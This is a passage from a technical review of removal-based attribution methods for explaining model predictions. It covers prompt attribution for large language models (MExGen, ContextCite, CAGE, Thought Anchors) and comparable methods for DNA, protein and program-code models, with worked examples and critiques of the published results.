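Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, take yet another approach and argue that statistical first principles build correctness into their score. They compare the probability of a response given the full prompt with its probability when one token is unknown, averaging over everything the token could have been. Both probabilities come from the model itself, so the score does measure what its definition promises. But, as with OLM, the average includes the original token. If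 the rest of the prompt gives that token a probability of q, the average is at least q times the response's probability under the full prompt, so

score ≤ log(1/q)

A token that the rest of the prompt predicts with probability 0.9 cannot score above 0.105, even if the response would be impossible without it.

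## How are prompts to large language models explained?

With a classifier, a removal method only has to record how the probability of one class changes. A chat model returns text, usually sampled, so the same prompt can produce a different answer each time. Prompts can run to thousands of tokens, and every altered copy requires another run of a large model. The strongest models are available only through an interface that does not expose gradients and often does not expose probabilities either. These conditions rule out many of the methods in the previous sections. However, long prompts can be divided into sentences and documents, and removing one of those usually leaves text that someone could have written.

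### Choosing the units

Part of a word or name is usually the worst unit to remove from a prompt. *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models* (Miglani, Yang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a prompt about Dave, a lawyer who lives in "Palm Coast, FL", that ends with "His personal interests include". Removing the token "Palm" leaves "Coast, FL", which is not a city in Florida, so the output may change because of the odd name rather than the lost information.

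Captum lets users write a prompt as a template with slots for the name, city, state, occupation and pronoun. Each slot has an original value and a baseline that replaces it, such as "Seattle" for "Palm Coast" and "doctor" for "lawyer". Every altered prompt is grammatical, but it can still be implausible. Changing only the city gives "Seattle, FL", and changing only the name pairs "Sarah" with "his". Miglani and colleagues suggest grouping such slots so that they change together, although they list all five separately in their own results.

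In those results, "Palm Coast" has the highest score for golf, 1.08. The scores are Shapley values for the log probability, so the city made golf about 2.9 times as likely on average. This is relative to other cities, so a baseline city that is also known for golf would probably give a much lower score. A template can estimate what the model would do with a different city, which is at least a well-defined question, but not what it would do without any city.

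A unit can also be much larger than a name. Miglani and colleagues scored four solved examples in a prompt that asks the model to label film reviews. All four lowered the model's confidence in "Positive" for a favourable review, including the only one labelled "Positive", which scored −0.28. Removing a whole example still leaves a complete prompt, which makes the result easier to trust, but the example's score doesn't show which of its words mattered.

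### From sentences to words

Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, start with large units and divide only the important ones. Their method, MExGen, explains answers and summaries based on a supplied text:

1. Split the text into sentences. Leave the question and the formatting of the prompt alone.
2. Drop sentences and run the model on each shortened text.
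3. Turn each new output into a number that shows how well it matches the original output.
4. Score each sentence by how much this number falls when the sentence is missing.
5. Split the highest-scoring sentences into phrases or words, and score the resulting mix of large and small units.

In one example, the text is about Beyoncé and the model answers that she was born and raised in Houston. Without the sentence about Houston, it answers "Not in the context", which scores 0.01 for how well it matches the original answer. Without the words "and raised", it answers that she was born in Houston, which scores 0.4.

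If the interface gives probabilities, step 3 can use the average log probability of the original output y, which has ℓ tokens, given the shortened text x:

S(x) = (1/ℓ) · Σ log p(yₜ | earlier tokens of y, x)

When the model's probabilities are unavailable, a smaller model has to measure how similar the two outputs are. This changes the explanation considerably. For a small summarisation model, scores based on text and scores based on probabilities had a rank correlation of only 0.43 to 0.58, depending on the similarity measure. Monteiro Paes and colleagues recommend using probabilities where they are available.

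The units were scored in three ways, the simplest of which is leave-one-out. C-LIME is a version of LIME that drops at most two or three units at once and uses 5 to 10 runs per unit instead of thousands in total. L-SHAP estimates Shapley values but combines each unit only with its neighbours. The table compares the results for Llama 3 8B with those of PartitionSHAP, the SHAP library's method for long texts. The figures measure how much the output changes as the top-ranked units are removed, up to 20 percent of the tokens (higher is better).

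| Task | C-LIME | L-SHAP | Leave-one-out | PartitionSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-sentence summaries (XSUM) | 22.4 | 22.2 | 22.1 | 20.2 |
| News summaries (CNN/Daily Mail) | 26.4 | 26.3 | 26.1 | 22.1 |
| Questions (SQuAD) | 56.4 | 57.0 | 54.9 | 38.5 |

All three versions of MExGen beat PartitionSHAP in this test. Part of the lead may come from MExGen removing text the same way the test does: both drop the units, while SHAP's text module normally replaces them with a mask token or "…". In a cleaner comparison on the small summarisation model, C-LIME and Captum's version of LIME used the same units and number of runs. C-LIME was clearly better, which suggests that removing fewer units at once helps, at least when the test removes only a fifth of the text.

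The three versions of MExGen differ only slightly in their results, but they need different numbers of model runs. Take an article with 20 sentences of 10 phrases each. For large models, MExGen first leaves out each sentence in turn, which takes 20 runs, and then splits the top quarter into phrases, leaving 15 sentences and 50 phrases, or 65 units. Leave-one-out needs 65 more runs, for a total of 85. C-LIME gets 200 more, as many as the article has phrases, for a total of 220. Leaving out every phrase once would take only 200. On these results, I would start with leave-one-out.

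Monteiro Paes and colleagues also tried filling the gaps with likely words from BERT, but measured no benefit over a fixed replacement such as an empty string. This agrees with what Pham and colleagues found for classifiers.

Asking the model which parts of the text it used takes less computation. DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, ranked the units of news articles almost as well this way as MExGen did, scoring 13.5 on the same kind of test against 14.1 for C-LIME. The gap was wider on the one-sentence summaries, at 10.5 against 12.7. For a smaller model, Granite 3.3 8B, MExGen scored about twice as high when it could use probabilities.

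In a user study with 88 machine-learning practitioners, 57 percent thought the explanations based on text similarity were more faithful, and 35 percent chose the ones based on probabilities. The automated tests favoured the explanations based on probabilities. These tests are better evidence here because people's ratings don't measure faithfulness.

### Fewer runs than sentences

Leave-one-out needs a run for every sentence, and it misses facts that the text states twice. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) deals with both problems by removing about half of the sentences at random in each run. The aim is to find the sentences that caused a statement, which are not always the ones that support it. If a model misreads a sentence and states something false, that sentence caused the statement but does not support it.

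ContextCite records the probability of the original statement in each run and converts it to log odds y. If v lists which sentences were present, the method chooses a constant b and weights w that minimise

average of (y − b − w·v)² + λ · Σ |wⱼ|

The weights are the scores. This kind of fit is called LASSO, and its second term pushes most weights to exactly zero. In an example about the weather in Antarctica, the text had 98 sentences and the method used 32 runs. Ordinary least squares can't determine 98 weights from 32 measurements, but LASSO can find a good solution if only a few sentences matter. Here two did, and their combined effect on the log odds of Llama 3 8B's answer was close to the sum of their separate effects. On news summaries and factual questions, too, usually only a few sentences changed the probability of a statement by a factor of two or more.

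If two sentences state the same fact, both are missing in about 8 of the 32 runs, so ContextCite can detect an effect that leave-one-out misses. However, the model receives a text with half its sentences missing. Each remaining sentence is intact, but a "he" or "this" may have lost the noun it refers to.

*Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) applies the same fit to individual tokens, again aiming to use fewer runs than there are tokens. But removing tokens at random again leaves gaps inside words and phrases. *AttriBoT* (2024) keeps leave-one-out and reduces the compute it needs, for example by computing the scores on a smaller model. The smaller that model is, the less its scores agree with those of the model being explained.

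### Interactions between parts of a prompt

A linear surrogate can't represent a question whose answer needs two documents together, or a phrase like "not bad". One solution is to give groups of units their own terms, but 1,000 units form 499,500 pairs and about 166 million triples.

*SPEX* (2025) writes the model's output as a Fourier decomposition, which has one coefficient for every group of units. For "not bad" under deletion, let s be 1 if "not" is present and −1 if it is missing, and define t the same way for "bad". The invented classifier's four outputs are then exactly

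f = 0.475 + 0.175s + 0.025t + 0.225st

The coefficient for the pair is larger than the coefficient for either word. It is 0.225, the same as the linear fit's error on all four texts in the section on LIME.

SPEX assumes that only a few coefficients are large, and finds them with techniques from channel coding, which engineers developed for sending messages over noisy connections. This lets it handle more than 1,000 units. According to the paper, the method can fail if many coefficients are large, and may still need too many runs for models that take a lot of compute to run.

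*ProxySPEX* (2025) fits a set of decision trees to the model's outputs, then looks for interactions in the trees. It uses a hierarchy in which large interactions tend to contain smaller ones. According to *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026), ProxySPEX is about as faithful as SPEX and uses a tenth of the model runs.

The same paper points out that people find such interactions hard to read. The human annotations that researchers compare with SPEX's results are flat lists of words, so they can show that SPEX found the right words but not that it grouped them correctly.

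### What the interface has to provide

Methods for generative models differ in what they need from the model, and this affects how they deal with sampling noise:

| Method | What the model must return | How it deals with sampling noise |
|---|---|---|
| ContextCite | the probability of a given statement | keeps the statement fixed |
| MExGen without probabilities | one answer per altered prompt | always takes the most likely next token |
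| Probabilistic attribution (Shilpika and colleagues) | probabilities for the whole vocabulary | keeps the response fixed |
| Distribution-based sensitivity analysis | many sampled answers per prompt | uses a statistical test |

Shilpika and colleagues ask the most of the model. To average over the alternatives to a prompt token, they need the probability of each one given the text on both sides. A language model provides only the probability given the text before it, but Bayes' rule supplies the rest:

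p(w | text before and after) ∝ p(w | text before) · p(text after | text before, w)

The model has to process the prompt with every vocabulary entry in turn at each position. With GPT-2's 50,257 tokens, a 20-token prompt takes about a million runs. Shilpika and colleagues therefore tested only seven prompts on eight models, the largest with 1.7 billion parameters. They suggest that future work limit the sum to the most likely tokens. Even without sampling, rounding on parallel hardware can make the probabilities vary slightly between identical runs, so Shilpika and colleagues force the computation to run the same way each time.

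An example from Shilpika and colleagues shows how hard it is to interpret a score for part of a word. Llama 3.2 1B gave a garbled answer to a question about a text labelled "Passage", which the tokenizer had split into "Pass" and "age". The token "age" had a negative score, and "entence" was a likely replacement. When the researchers changed the label to "Sentence", the model gave a coherent answer, and the nonsense word "Passentence" worked just as well. They present this as a way to find and fix the causes of poor output. But a negative score means that the likely alternatives make the garbled answer more probable on average. The probability of the coherent answer may have risen even more, so the example shows that the token matters but doesn't confirm the sign of its score.

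Distribution-based sensitivity analysis, from *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models*, needs only text from the model, but a lot of it. It works as follows:

1. Ask GPT-4 for synonyms of each word in the prompt.
2. Sample 40 answers to the original prompt and 40 to each prompt with a synonym in it.
3. Turn every answer into a vector with a separate embedding model, so that answers with the same meaning are close together even if their wording differs.
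4. Compute the energy distance between the two groups of answers, which is twice the average distance between the groups minus the average distance within each group.
5. Mix the 80 answers, divide them at random into two new groups of 40, and compute the distance again. Repeat this 500 times.

The p-value is the share of random divisions whose distance is at least as large as that of the real division. If the synonym made no difference, the real division is like any random one, so its distance should not be unusually large. The test therefore separates an effect of the synonym from variation due to sampling. Testing a prompt of 60 words with three synonyms each requires 7,240 answers.

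In an example about a patient with heart failure, none of the five highest-ranked words had a significant effect, and the paper concludes that the model is stable. That conclusion is too strong, because the method averages the p-values over a word's synonyms. If one synonym changes the answers drastically, with a p-value of 0.001, and two others give 0.5, the average is 0.33 and the word's effect is not counted as significant.

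Using synonyms also limits what the scores can show. If "lawyer" and "attorney" lead to the same answers, "lawyer" scores near zero, even if the answers depend entirely on the person's occupation. The method measures sensitivity to wording, which is useful for an audit, but a low score doesn't show that the model ignored the information.

### Following the credit through the reasoning

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, which creates a new problem for attribution. Suppose a prompt contains the sentence "The box holds 12 apples", and the model writes "There are 12 apples" and then "Half of them is 6". ContextCite measures how likely a chosen statement is given the prompt and the response so far. If we remove the sentence about the box from the prompt, the "12" is still in the response, so the "6" remains likely and the removed sentence gets a score close to zero.

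Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, pass the credit back through the intermediate sentences. Their method, CAGE, starts by scoring how much each sentence in the response depends on every earlier sentence, whether in the prompt or the response. Any attribution method can supply these scores. CAGE then sets negative scores to zero and divides the rest so that they add up to 1 for each sentence of the response. If A is the table of these shares, the total influence is

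A + A² + A³ + … = A(I − A)⁻¹

where I is the identity matrix. A contains the direct influence, A² the influence through one intermediate sentence, and so on.

In the apple example, suppose the prompt has one sentence about the box and another that asks for half. "There are 12 apples" gets 0.9 of its credit from the box and 0.1 from the request. "Half of them is 6" gets 0.8 from "There are 12 apples" and 0.2 from the request, so the box gets no direct credit for the final answer. CAGE gives the box 0.8 · 0.9 = 0.72 and the request 0.2 + 0.8 · 0.1 = 0.28.

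Walker and Ewetz tested CAGE on Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They added irrelevant sentences to school maths problems and counted how many of the original sentences got between half and one and a half times an equal share of the credit. CAGE improved this measure in 17 of 20 comparisons, by 40 percent on average. With Llama 3 8B and simple sentence removal, it rose from 0.26 to 0.44. The measure assumes that every original sentence matters about equally, so a method scores higher if it spreads credit evenly, which may happen anyway when credit passes through many steps.

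Deletion tests don't have that bias, and CAGE beat direct credit in all 80 comparisons in the main results. These tests replace sentences with end-of-sequence tokens, which would not normally appear in the middle of a prompt. Both methods are tested this way, so CAGE's advantage is still fairly convincing. The replacement used to compute the underlying scores hardly mattered. On the maths problems with Llama 3 8B, CAGE scored 0.218 with ReAGent's likely words and 0.221 with end-of-sequence tokens (lower is better), though the test itself favours the second.

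The normalisation has a drawback that these tests don't detect. It always gives the prompt a total credit of 1, even if the model answered from memory and every influence was tiny. In that case, ContextCite can give every sentence a score near zero. CAGE also discards negative influence, so a sentence that made the answer less likely looks the same as an irrelevant one. Walker and Ewetz defend this choice by arguing that negative values make the sums unstable and can cancel out information.

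### Letting the model rewrite its own step

CAGE traces an answer back to the prompt. We can also ask which steps in the reasoning determined the answer, and here the model itself can supply the replacements. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, do this for each sentence in a chain of reasoning:

1. Cut the reasoning off just before the sentence, let the model continue to a final answer, and repeat this 100 times.
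2. Do the same from just after the sentence.
3. From the first set, keep only the continuations that begin with a sentence of clearly different meaning.
4. Compute the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the final answers in the two sets. This is the sentence's importance.

Each replacement is text the model generated at that point under its normal settings, so it is in-distribution by construction. No other removal operator in this report has that guarantee for a model without special training. The guarantee applies only to text the model generates, because a user's prompt does not come from the model.

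Without step 3, a sentence that the model nearly always writes would seem unimportant, which is the problem OLM has with predictable words. But if 95 of the 100 continuations begin with much the same sentence, step 3 leaves only five to compare. Small samples of answers differ by chance even if the sentence has no effect, and the divergence can't be negative, so noise tends to raise the score. A shuffling test like the one in distribution-based sensitivity analysis could show which scores are higher than chance would produce.

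Bogdan and colleagues applied this method to a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek. They chose 10 hard maths problems that the model solved between 25 and 75 percent of the time, and analysed one correct and one incorrect solution to each. The solutions averaged 144 sentences, so analysing every sentence in a solution of that length takes about 14,400 continuations. The most important sentences were those in which the model made a plan or expressed doubt, such as when it went back to reconsider a step.

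An older test gives a different answer. It interrupts the model before and after each sentence and forces it to state a final answer at once. By this measure, sentences that calculate something matter most. The two results are compatible because they answer different questions. One of the problems asks how many binary digits the hexadecimal number 66666 has, and the model first heads for 20, since each of the five digits normally takes four bits. Once it has decided to count four bits per digit, the multiplication is almost inevitable. Forcing an answer shows when the model has the number, whereas resampling shows where it could still have gone another way. (The first 6 needs only three bits, so the correct answer is 19.)

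Resampling measures a sentence's total effect, including its indirect effects through later sentences. To find direct links between sentences, Bogdan and colleagues also blocked all attention to one sentence and measured how the predictions for later sentences changed. Because this could push the model out-of-distribution, they compared the results with those from resampling. The correlation was positive for 19 of the 20 solutions but averaged only 0.20, or 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. They consider this substantial, given that the two methods measure partly different effects, but it is too weak to show that blocking attention is harmless.

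*Flying Pigs, FaR and Beyond* (2025) used the same kind of analysis to study how models reason from premises that contradict their prior knowledge. The answers depended mainly on sentences that recall facts or express uncertainty. When the prompt had the model first acknowledge that the premises were counterfactual, accuracy rose, and planning and calculation became the most important steps. The paper presents this as strong evidence that conflicting knowledge had been interfering with the models' reasoning. The shift is consistent with that explanation but doesn't establish it, because the new prompt may also have changed which kinds of sentences the models wrote.

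## Are the problems the same for DNA, proteins and program code?

DNA letters are discrete, like words, so they can't change by a tiny amount. But there are only four, so we can replace a letter with each of the other three instead of with a blank.

### Trying every letter

Koo, Majdandzic and colleagues (2021), in *Global importance analysis*, call in silico mutagenesis (mutation simulated on a computer) the gold standard for interpreting neural networks in genomics. The method changes one letter at a time to each of the three others, runs the model on each changed sequence, and subtracts the original output from the new one. A sequence of L letters needs 3L runs plus one for the original. That makes 601 runs for 200 letters, compared with about 610,000 for a 20-token input using BERT's vocabulary.

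This gives three scores per position, one for each replacement. To draw a map, Koo and colleagues combine them into one number per position, the square root of the sum of the squared scores. If replacing an A changes the output by −2, −2 and −4, the A scores √24, or about 4.9. Changes of +2, +2 and +4 would give the same score, so only the separate values show the direction of the effect.

Every input consists of real letters, so the scores can't depend on how the network treats a blank or a point between two letters. A mutated sequence could still be out-of-distribution, but often it won't be far from the training data. Koo and colleagues trained their network on data from an experiment whose short RNA fragments cover every possible run of nine letters at least 16 times. No collection of texts could cover runs of words this thoroughly, because BERT's vocabulary allows 28 trillion runs of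 just three tokens.

### Several copies of a signal

In silico mutagenesis changes one letter at a time, so, like occlusion, it has trouble with interactions. The network of Koo and colleagues predicts how strongly a protein binds to a piece of RNA. The protein RBFOX1 prefers the pattern UGCAUG, and one sequence with a high predicted score contained it exactly. Another sequence also had a high score, though its best match differed from the pattern by two letters. Its mutagenesis map showed several of these weak sites, which suggested that together they made up for the lack of an exact match. But changing single letters can't measure what a whole site contributes, or whether the contributions of several sites add up.

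Global importance analysis tests this by inserting patterns:

1. Generate 1,000 random sequences of 41 letters, for example by drawing each letter according to its frequency at that position.
2. Run the network on each sequence, with and without the pattern written over a fixed stretch.
3. Average the differences.

importance of a pattern = (1/N) Σ [ f(xₙ with the pattern) − f(xₙ) ]

Koo and colleagues inserted one, two and three copies of UGCAUG, and did the same with the weaker AGAAUG. The effects added up, except that two copies very close together had less effect, as we would expect if two bound proteins obstruct each other. The output generally did not level off after one copy, so the redundancy that hid "brilliant" and "wonderful" from occlusion is mostly absent here.

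Because the backgrounds are random, this is an interventional average. Random RNA works here, unlike random words, because the training fragments were diverse. Koo and colleagues got similar results with seven kinds of background, but they warn that other datasets may need backgrounds chosen more carefully.

A random background can also hide an effect that depends on context. The protein VTS1 binds its pattern in the loop of a folded RNA, and mutagenesis maps showed the pattern in sequences with high and low scores alike. Koo and colleagues therefore built backgrounds that fold into a stem and a loop, and found that the pattern raised the score more in the loop. Because the result is an average, it describes the network's general behaviour and doesn't explain any single prediction.

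### Surrogates without a blank

*Interpreting cis-regulatory mechanisms from genomic deep neural networks using surrogate models* (Seitz, McCandlish and colleagues, 2024) introduced SQUID for DNA. Like LIME, SQUID fits a surrogate model, but it does so on mutated sequences, so it needs no blank. It makes 100,000 copies of a sequence and mutates each letter at a rate of 10 percent.

In a stretch of 20 letters, SQUID changes two on average, far fewer than LIME removes from 20 words. A given pair of letters therefore changes together in only one copy out of 100. SQUID still gets about 1,000 such copies because it makes about 100,000 in total, which is practical with small genomic networks but much less so with a large language model.

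SQUID also uses a nonlinear surrogate. It adds up the effects of the letters to get a number φ, then predicts the output as g(φ), where g is a fitted curve. The curve matters at the seven-letter site TGAGTCA, where the protein AP-1 binds. Almost any two changes to this site reduced the network's output to near its background level, and further changes could hardly reduce it more. A linear model can't level off like this. For one sequence, a linear version of LIME explained 58 percent of the variation in the outputs, and SQUID explained 86 percent.

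Seitz and colleagues also compared maps of 50 human DNA sequences containing this site. SQUID's maps varied less from sequence to sequence than those of in silico mutagenesis, gradients or LIME. This is weak evidence of faithfulness, because a method that drew the same map every time would score best on this comparison. Seitz and colleagues want to recover the biology, so they treat some of the network's letter-by-letter variation as noise. In silico mutagenesis measures that variation exactly, so it is better for finding out how this network responds to a particular mutation.

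SpliceAI predicts where cells cut RNA before joining the pieces. In *PoolParty*, Liu, Cordero and Kinney (2026) designed sequences to test how a decoy cutting site affects SpliceAI's prediction for the real site nearby. They inserted 2,000 nine-letter decoys at 100 positions each. Every sequence had a control with only one letter changed, to disable the decoy.

It is hard to think of a better removal operator, because the control keeps the length, the positions and every other letter. It depends on biologists knowing which letter disables the site, and we know of no such switch for "bad". A surrogate with smooth curves for the decoy's strength and position, and for their interaction, explained 82 percent of the variation in held-out results on one side of the real site and 71 percent on the other. (These results were averages over 20 decoys, which are easier to predict than single outputs.)

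### Letters inside longer tokens

Some genomic language models group letters into tokens, which brings back several of the earlier problems. The DNA classifier of Berman and colleagues, whose learned soft mask came up earlier, reads six letters at a time. In silico mutagenesis still works because we can change a letter before tokenization, but the model then receives a different one of its 4,096 tokens, whose embedding may not be close to the original's. Masking a token hides six letters at once, so the score can't show which of them mattered.

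When DNA is split into fixed-length tokens that don't overlap, deleting a letter is worse than substituting one, because all later letters move up by one and nearly every later token changes. DNABERT-2 uses tokens of varying length, so even a substitution can change how the surrounding letters are grouped. These effects come from tokenization, not from grammar or meaning.

Explanation methods also disagree on DNA, despite its small alphabet. Zhou, Huang and Li (2026), in *Position*, applied five methods to three genomic language models that predict where proteins bind. The highest average rank correlation between two methods was 0.373, for in silico mutagenesis and LIME. Researchers who use only one method would not see this disagreement, and 86 percent of the 3,575 papers surveyed by Zhou and colleagues used only one.

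GATA1, a protein with a binding site of about six DNA letters, was included to test how precisely token-based models can locate a site. On one of the models, the median overlap between the highlighted stretch and the known site was only 0.2 to 0.4. The overlap was about as low for MAX, which was chosen as an easy case, so long tokens aren't the obvious cause. A low overlap may also mean that the model doesn't use the known site, in which case a faithful explanation shouldn't highlight it.

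In their deletion test, Zhou and colleagues replaced letters with N, the code for an unknown base. The evaluation therefore used a blank again, even though they could have substituted real letters.

### Every amino acid at every position

Proteins are chains of 20 kinds of amino acid. Zhang, Wayment-Steele and colleagues (2024), in *Protein language models learn evolutionary statistics of interacting sequence motifs*, studied ESM-2, a model trained to fill in masked amino acids. Their categorical Jacobian tries every amino acid at every position and records the change in all the outputs:

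J[i, a, j, b] = logit of b at position j after setting position i to a − the same logit for the original protein

For a protein of 300 amino acids, the method takes 5,701 runs and produces 36 million numbers. Taking the square root of the sum of squares over all pairs of a and b, with some corrections for background, gives one number for each pair of positions. A high number suggests that the two positions touch in the folded protein, because a change at one often requires a compensating change at the other. Among the highest-scoring pairs that were far apart in the chain, 80 percent touched, compared with 67 percent for a linear model fitted to related proteins.

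Zhang and colleagues also tried moving ESM-2's one-hot input only slightly, as a gradient does, and the model's output barely changed. Larger steps gave more accurate contacts, and real substitutions gave the most accurate ones. This is some of the clearest evidence that tiny changes to a token can mislead even when the tokens aren't words.

Discreteness may matter less than the lack of an order among the possible values. Reynolds and Pan (2025), in *Benchmarking interpretability of deep learning for predictive genomics*, trained networks to predict people's height from over half a million genetic variants, using the number of copies that each person carries: 0, 1 or 2. They planted 400 artificial variants with known effects. Averaging the importance scores over inputs with random noise increased the share of planted variants in the top 1 percent by about 0.16. Noise can produce a value such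 as 1.3 copies, which no person can carry but which still lies between 1 and 2, whereas amino acids have no such order.

A sequence of real amino acids can still be unfamiliar to a protein language model. *Protein Language Models Fail To Capture Contact Predictions Under Invariant Relabeling* (2026) relabels the amino acids in a way that preserves the statistics from which a linear model infers contacts, and the language models' contact predictions fail. The relabelled proteins can be written in the model's vocabulary, but they are unlike anything in the training data.

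With a small alphabet, trying every replacement takes little compute, but there are fewer outputs to measure. *Detecting and quantifying overparametrization in RNA language models with REDIAL* (Teng, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) found the categorical Jacobian too noisy for RNA, because the model has only about four outputs per position. The paper instead records the change in the model's internal vectors, which have 640 numbers per position in one of the paper's models. Mutating letter 11 of a folded RNA strongly changed the vector at letter 22, which letter 11 pairs with in the actual fold.

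Protein contacts can also be found much faster. *Protein contacts are already in the attention* (Thorstenson, 2026) averages a few attention heads from a single run, chosen using 10 proteins of known structure. On 29 proteins released after ESM-2's training data, this was 9 percentage points more accurate than the categorical Jacobian. Both methods did 30 to 36 points worse than on the older benchmark, perhaps partly because the model had memorised proteins similar to those in that benchmark. These comparisons test how well the scores match real structures. The Jacobian still records exactly how the model responds to each substitution, whether or not that response matches the structure.

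### Code that a parser accepts

Program code is closer to text than DNA or proteins are. Its vocabulary is large, and deleting a token often breaks the grammar. But a parser, which works out the grammatical structure of code, can automatically check whether each altered input is still grammatical.

Rabin, Hellendoorn and Alipour (2021), in *Understanding Neural Code Intelligence through Program Simplification*, studied models that predict a Java method's name from its code. As in input reduction, their tool deletes tokens or characters as long as the prediction stays the same. It reduced one method, which sets up a screen in an Android app, to "d onCreate(u ve){s.onCreate();}", and Code2Vec, a 2019 model, still predicted the name onCreate with a probability of 0.79. The parser accepts this code because "d" could be a type name, but no programmer would write it, so grammatical code can be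 as implausible as a review reduced to two words.

Code2Vec can only process code that parses, so the tool discards any candidate that doesn't. When it deleted whole tokens, it generated an average of 351 candidates per program, of which 37 parsed and 34 also kept the prediction. It therefore rejected most candidates because they didn't parse, and only about 3 because the prediction changed. Many of the tokens left at the end may be there because the code wouldn't parse without them, even if they don't affect the prediction.

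Rabin, Hussain and Alipour (2022), in *Syntax-Guided Program Reduction for Understanding Neural Code Intelligence Models*, avoid this waste by removing whole branches of the program's parse tree, so every candidate parses. This removed 20 percent more tokens and took half the time. They define a key token as one that survives in at least half of the reduced programs with the same method name. If we compare their lists for the ten most common names, many of the key tokens differ:

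| Model | Key tokens, deleting any token | Key tokens, following the syntax | On both lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code2Vec | 50 | 46 | 33 |
| Code2Seq | 39 | 24 | 19 |

A third of Code2Vec's key tokens disappeared, and half of Code2Seq's. For methods called "equals", for example, Code2Vec's list lost "if" and "instanceof" and gained "return". The difference must come from the search rather than from unfamiliar inputs distorting the earlier list, because both models only read code that parses. Deleting "if" alone leaves code that doesn't parse, so the word stays unless the search removes the whole statement.

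With code, we can also check the lists without damaging the program, because renaming a variable throughout a program doesn't change what it does. In the 2022 study, renaming variables from the syntax-guided list changed Code2Seq's prediction 38 percent of the time, compared with 19 percent for the other list. For Code2Vec, the figures were 18 and 15 percent. The syntax-guided list seems more selective, but it is also shorter, and for Code2Seq it led to fewer changed predictions in total, 80 compared with 102. The test covers only variables, so it can't show whether "if" or "return" belongs on the list.
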